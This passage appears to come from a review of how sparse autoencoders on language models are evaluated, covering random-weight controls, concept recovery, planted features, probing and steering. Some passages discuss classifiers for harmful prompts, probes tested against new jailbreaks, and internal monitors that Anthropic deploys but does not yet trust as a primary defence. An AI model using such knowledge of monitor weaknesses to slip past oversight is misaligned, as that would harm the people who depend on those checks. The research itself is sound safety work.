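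Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for small models such as Pythia 70M. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can produce interpretable features because its input already has structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a layer's random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the output is still a sum of the same few active features, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Real transformers are more complicated, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this structure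 or also add to it.

Many of the features from random models respond to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The interpretability scores did not reflect this difference because simple features are easy to explain.

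Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar control on Pythia 1B and found that SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most SAEBench metrics. But the problem extends beyond random language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

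No one appears to have published a test of Anthropic's two evals on random transformers. Single-word features would probably do well on both evals. Given examples of a "papers" feature and a "trainers" feature, Claude could easily sort a new text containing one of those words. In the contrastive eval, Claude could find the right sentence by looking for the word, as with the "coff" feature.

Even if random models scored well, the evals could still be useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same model, which is how Anthropic used them in August 2024. That comparison would be misleading if one design had more single-word features than another, because the design with simpler features could score higher while representing less of what the model had learned. Reporting how widely features' activations were spread over tokens alongside the eval scores would help show whether this had happened.

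## How many known concepts the features recover, and how useful they are

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published three months before the contrastive eval, Anthropic searched for features that matched particular concepts. The contrastive eval uses named concepts only to generate test sentences. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most strongly active on the last token. They had Sonnet explain what each one responded to. A human rater then decided whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. An explanation that mentioned Feynman only as an example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count.

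Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 out of 32) in its SAE with 34 million features. The search could have missed a borough's feature if that feature was active only on an earlier token or was not among the five strongest. It could also have counted features that fire on only some mentions of a borough, because the rater judged explanations and did not test the features on new text.

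### Why rare concepts lack features

Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. In all three of their SAEs, the chance that a concept had a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

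About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, which left about 12 million. A concept has a slightly better than even chance of having its own feature when its frequency is about one divided by the number of live features. For this SAE, that is once in every 12 million tokens. The smallest SAE had about 1 million live features. The largest had 32 times as many features in total, but could represent concepts only about 11 times rarer at the same odds. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The amount of training data would probably have to grow in proportion.

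The frequencies are approximate because the team counted a name wherever it appeared between two spaces, and a word such as "lead" does not always refer to the element. The SAEs were trained on much the same mixture of text as Sonnet, so the result cannot show whether a rare concept lacks a feature because the SAE saw too little of it or because Sonnet did.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the SAE's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The missing 40% of boroughs may be represented this way. If so, their lack of dedicated features would do little harm to reconstruction, but someone who wanted to monitor one of those boroughs would have no single feature to watch.

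### Early tests with firmer ground truth

Two projects in 2024 used small models and narrow tasks, where researchers could say in advance what the model had to represent. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model needs to represent the two names and their order. For each name in each role, the researchers averaged the activations from all prompts with that name in that role, then subtracted the overall average. This gave them a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each thing they knew mattered.

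Makelov and colleagues changed a name inside the model by subtracting one direction and adding another. More than 80% of the time, the model made the same prediction as when they substituted activations from a real prompt with the new name. SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence did worse, even with up to six features changed. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more feature changes to have a clear effect. The SAEs had not been tuned thoroughly, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

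The researchers also found that a concept can lack a feature even when it is common. In one part of the model that represented both names, the SAEs learned features for many of the names that were the right answer but few for the repeated names, whose directions were slightly weaker. When they weakened the directions for the right-answer names, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names.

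Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. These models learn to track the board, which gives a natural list of concepts, such as a knight on f3. Chess has 768 combinations of piece and square, and Othello has 128. For each one, the researchers found the feature that detected it best and recorded its F1 score:

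F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the feature is right when it fires, and recall is how often it fires when the concept is present. Coverage, the researchers' name for the average of these best scores, was 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello. Linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The high probe scores show that the information was present in the models, but the SAEs had not isolated it in single features.

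Coverage of 0.48 could come from near-perfect features for half the concepts or mediocre features for all of them, so it does not mean that the SAE found 48% of the concepts. The second measure, board reconstruction, used every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 and counted a piece as present if any of its features fired. The scores rose to 0.85 and 0.95, which suggests that many features were accurate but partial. For example, a feature that is always right but fires on only a quarter of the boards with a knight on f3 has an F1 score of 0.4, yet four such features could together cover all of those boards.

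SAEs trained on models with random weights had coverage of only 0.11 and 0.27, and their board reconstruction scores were below 0.1. Measuring how well SAEs recover specific concepts therefore distinguished trained models from random ones, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do for large language models.

### Planted features

Board states are still concepts that people chose, and the models may represent the games in other terms. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct size and sparsity, with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. They compared each planted direction with the closest learned direction using cosine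 similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The tests covered TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself.

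When all the planted features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The team's explanation is that TopK's strict limit on active features for each token leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the data.

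In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while each of the others recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest.

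This agrees with Anthropic's finding about rare concepts, but the percentages are not estimates for language models. Changing only the frequencies lowered TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%. The planted features were also active independently of one another. Real concepts often occur together, and the team expects this would make recovery harder.

For real language models, where the true features are unknown, the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions with random parts. One version froze every feature's decoder direction at its random starting value. Another froze the encoder, which determines when features fire. A third let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or more. The close interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 appear to come from comparing this third version with ordinary SAEs. It also scored close to ordinary SAEs at detecting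 concepts from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The third version is less random than it sounds, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. The stricter versions did worse on most tests. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. With fixed decoder directions, the score for editing facts was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs.

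Concept detection was the exception. SAEs with completely fixed decoder directions and ordinary SAEs both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. The team suggests that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. A search for the best-matching feature therefore needs a random baseline, or it will overstate recovery.

### Human annotations of images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes of birds or 80 kinds of object, and matched each label to a feature or a small group of features. Because larger dictionaries produce better matches even without training, they used an untrained SAE of the same size as a baseline and subtracted its F1 score from the trained SAE's.

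For object labels, groups of up to ten Matryoshka SAE features scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline when the SAE had 256 features and 0.40 above it when the SAE had 2,048. On the bird attributes, every SAE design scored well below linear probes. Groups matched the labels better than single features did, as in the board games. Rarity mattered here too. For example, few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the features matched to that attribute showed it.

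The researchers also edited images to change one thing, such as by removing an umbrella, and checked whether the matched features changed accordingly. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. A feature can match a label well on ordinary photographs because it responds to something that usually appears with the labelled object. The feature that best matched "sports ball", for example, responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball.

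### Why the recovery figures cannot be combined

The 60%, 0.48 and 7–9% in these studies measure recovery in three different ways. If a feature fires on half of all mentions of Camden and on nothing else, it would probably count as a complete success in Anthropic's search, because its explanation would name Camden. Its F1 score would be 0.67. The planted-feature test compares a feature's direction with the true one, regardless of when the feature fires, and nobody knows the true direction for Camden.

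The percentage of concepts recovered also depends on which concepts are tested. If the frequency rule holds, the same SAE will recover a higher percentage of capital cities than of villages. A recovery percentage is informative only alongside the list of concepts and the definition of a match, and it is most useful for comparing SAEs on the same test.

### Detecting known concepts

A feature that matches a concept still has to be more useful than simpler tools. For detection, the main alternative is a linear probe on the model's raw activations. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared the two at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They trained some classifiers on the SAE's features and others on the raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons.

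Features did better than raw activations on prompts that looked very different from the training data. On a set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64 text, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. On the only non-synthetic dataset, raw activations did slightly better in a test on Claude 3 Sonnet. To get good results from features, the team also had to train the SAEs on additional biology text and use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The team concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable when accuracy mattered most.

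In one of its side experiments, a classifier trained only on what the SAE had failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the features, which complicates the comparison. The team did not investigate further, but suspected that shrinkage had left traces of every feature in the remainder.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar comparison in 2025 and reached a more negative conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 examples to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do better on these examples, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

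The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well to new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap was partly due to information the SAEs lost. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on new data.

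Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They based this on several projects by different groups, including some with disappointing results for steering and for removing knowledge from models, and said the probing results alone would not have been enough. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiment did not really test SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and wrote that they were now less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better. Whatever the reason, the result still counts against using SAEs for this task.

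### Benchmarks and steering

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, covers more uses. It scores SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including how well SAEs can be used to remove biology knowledge from a model, change one fact without disturbing others, and stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks. Among the SAEs, Matryoshka designs did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, though they were slightly worse at reconstruction for a given L0.

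One of the eight measures concerns feature absorption, which helps explain why features with clear meanings can be unreliable. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that activates both a "pig" and a "mammal" feature on pigs uses two features when one would be enough. It can become sparser by having the pig feature represent both meanings and leaving the mammal feature inactive on pigs. A detector based on the mammal feature would then miss every pig, even though the feature's activations elsewhere would look consistent.

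Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering (adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output). They trained 90 SAEs on three open models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score. To measure steering, they used a language model to judge whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

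The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token. For those with 160 or more, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

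Many features barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability scores fell to about zero. This is probably because the interpretability score measures when a feature fires, which the SAE's encoder determines, while steering uses the decoder direction. Anthropic's contrastive and sort evals also measure only when features fire, so there is little reason to expect them to predict steering much better.

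### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these results with the successes of SAEs. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can usually collect examples and train a probe for it. An SAE needs no labels, so its advantage is in finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

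In both classifier studies, SAE features helped researchers find flaws in the training data. Anthropic's classifier used a feature for academic formatting instructions as evidence that a prompt was harmless, because such instructions were more common in the harmless training examples. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues discovered through a question-mark feature that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected their data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But other researchers had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe, so SAEs may not be necessary even for this.

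Marks described a use that fits neither category, in which the concept is known but no data isolates it. A classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may also rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, no one can train a probe that separates them, but a person can read the features' descriptions and remove the features about gender. Marks considered problems like this more important than finding unknown concepts. The evidence for this use is still limited, because deleting gendered words also worked well in the biography example.

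Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the August 2024 note, wrote that the team would focus on safety work with nearer-term benefits. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
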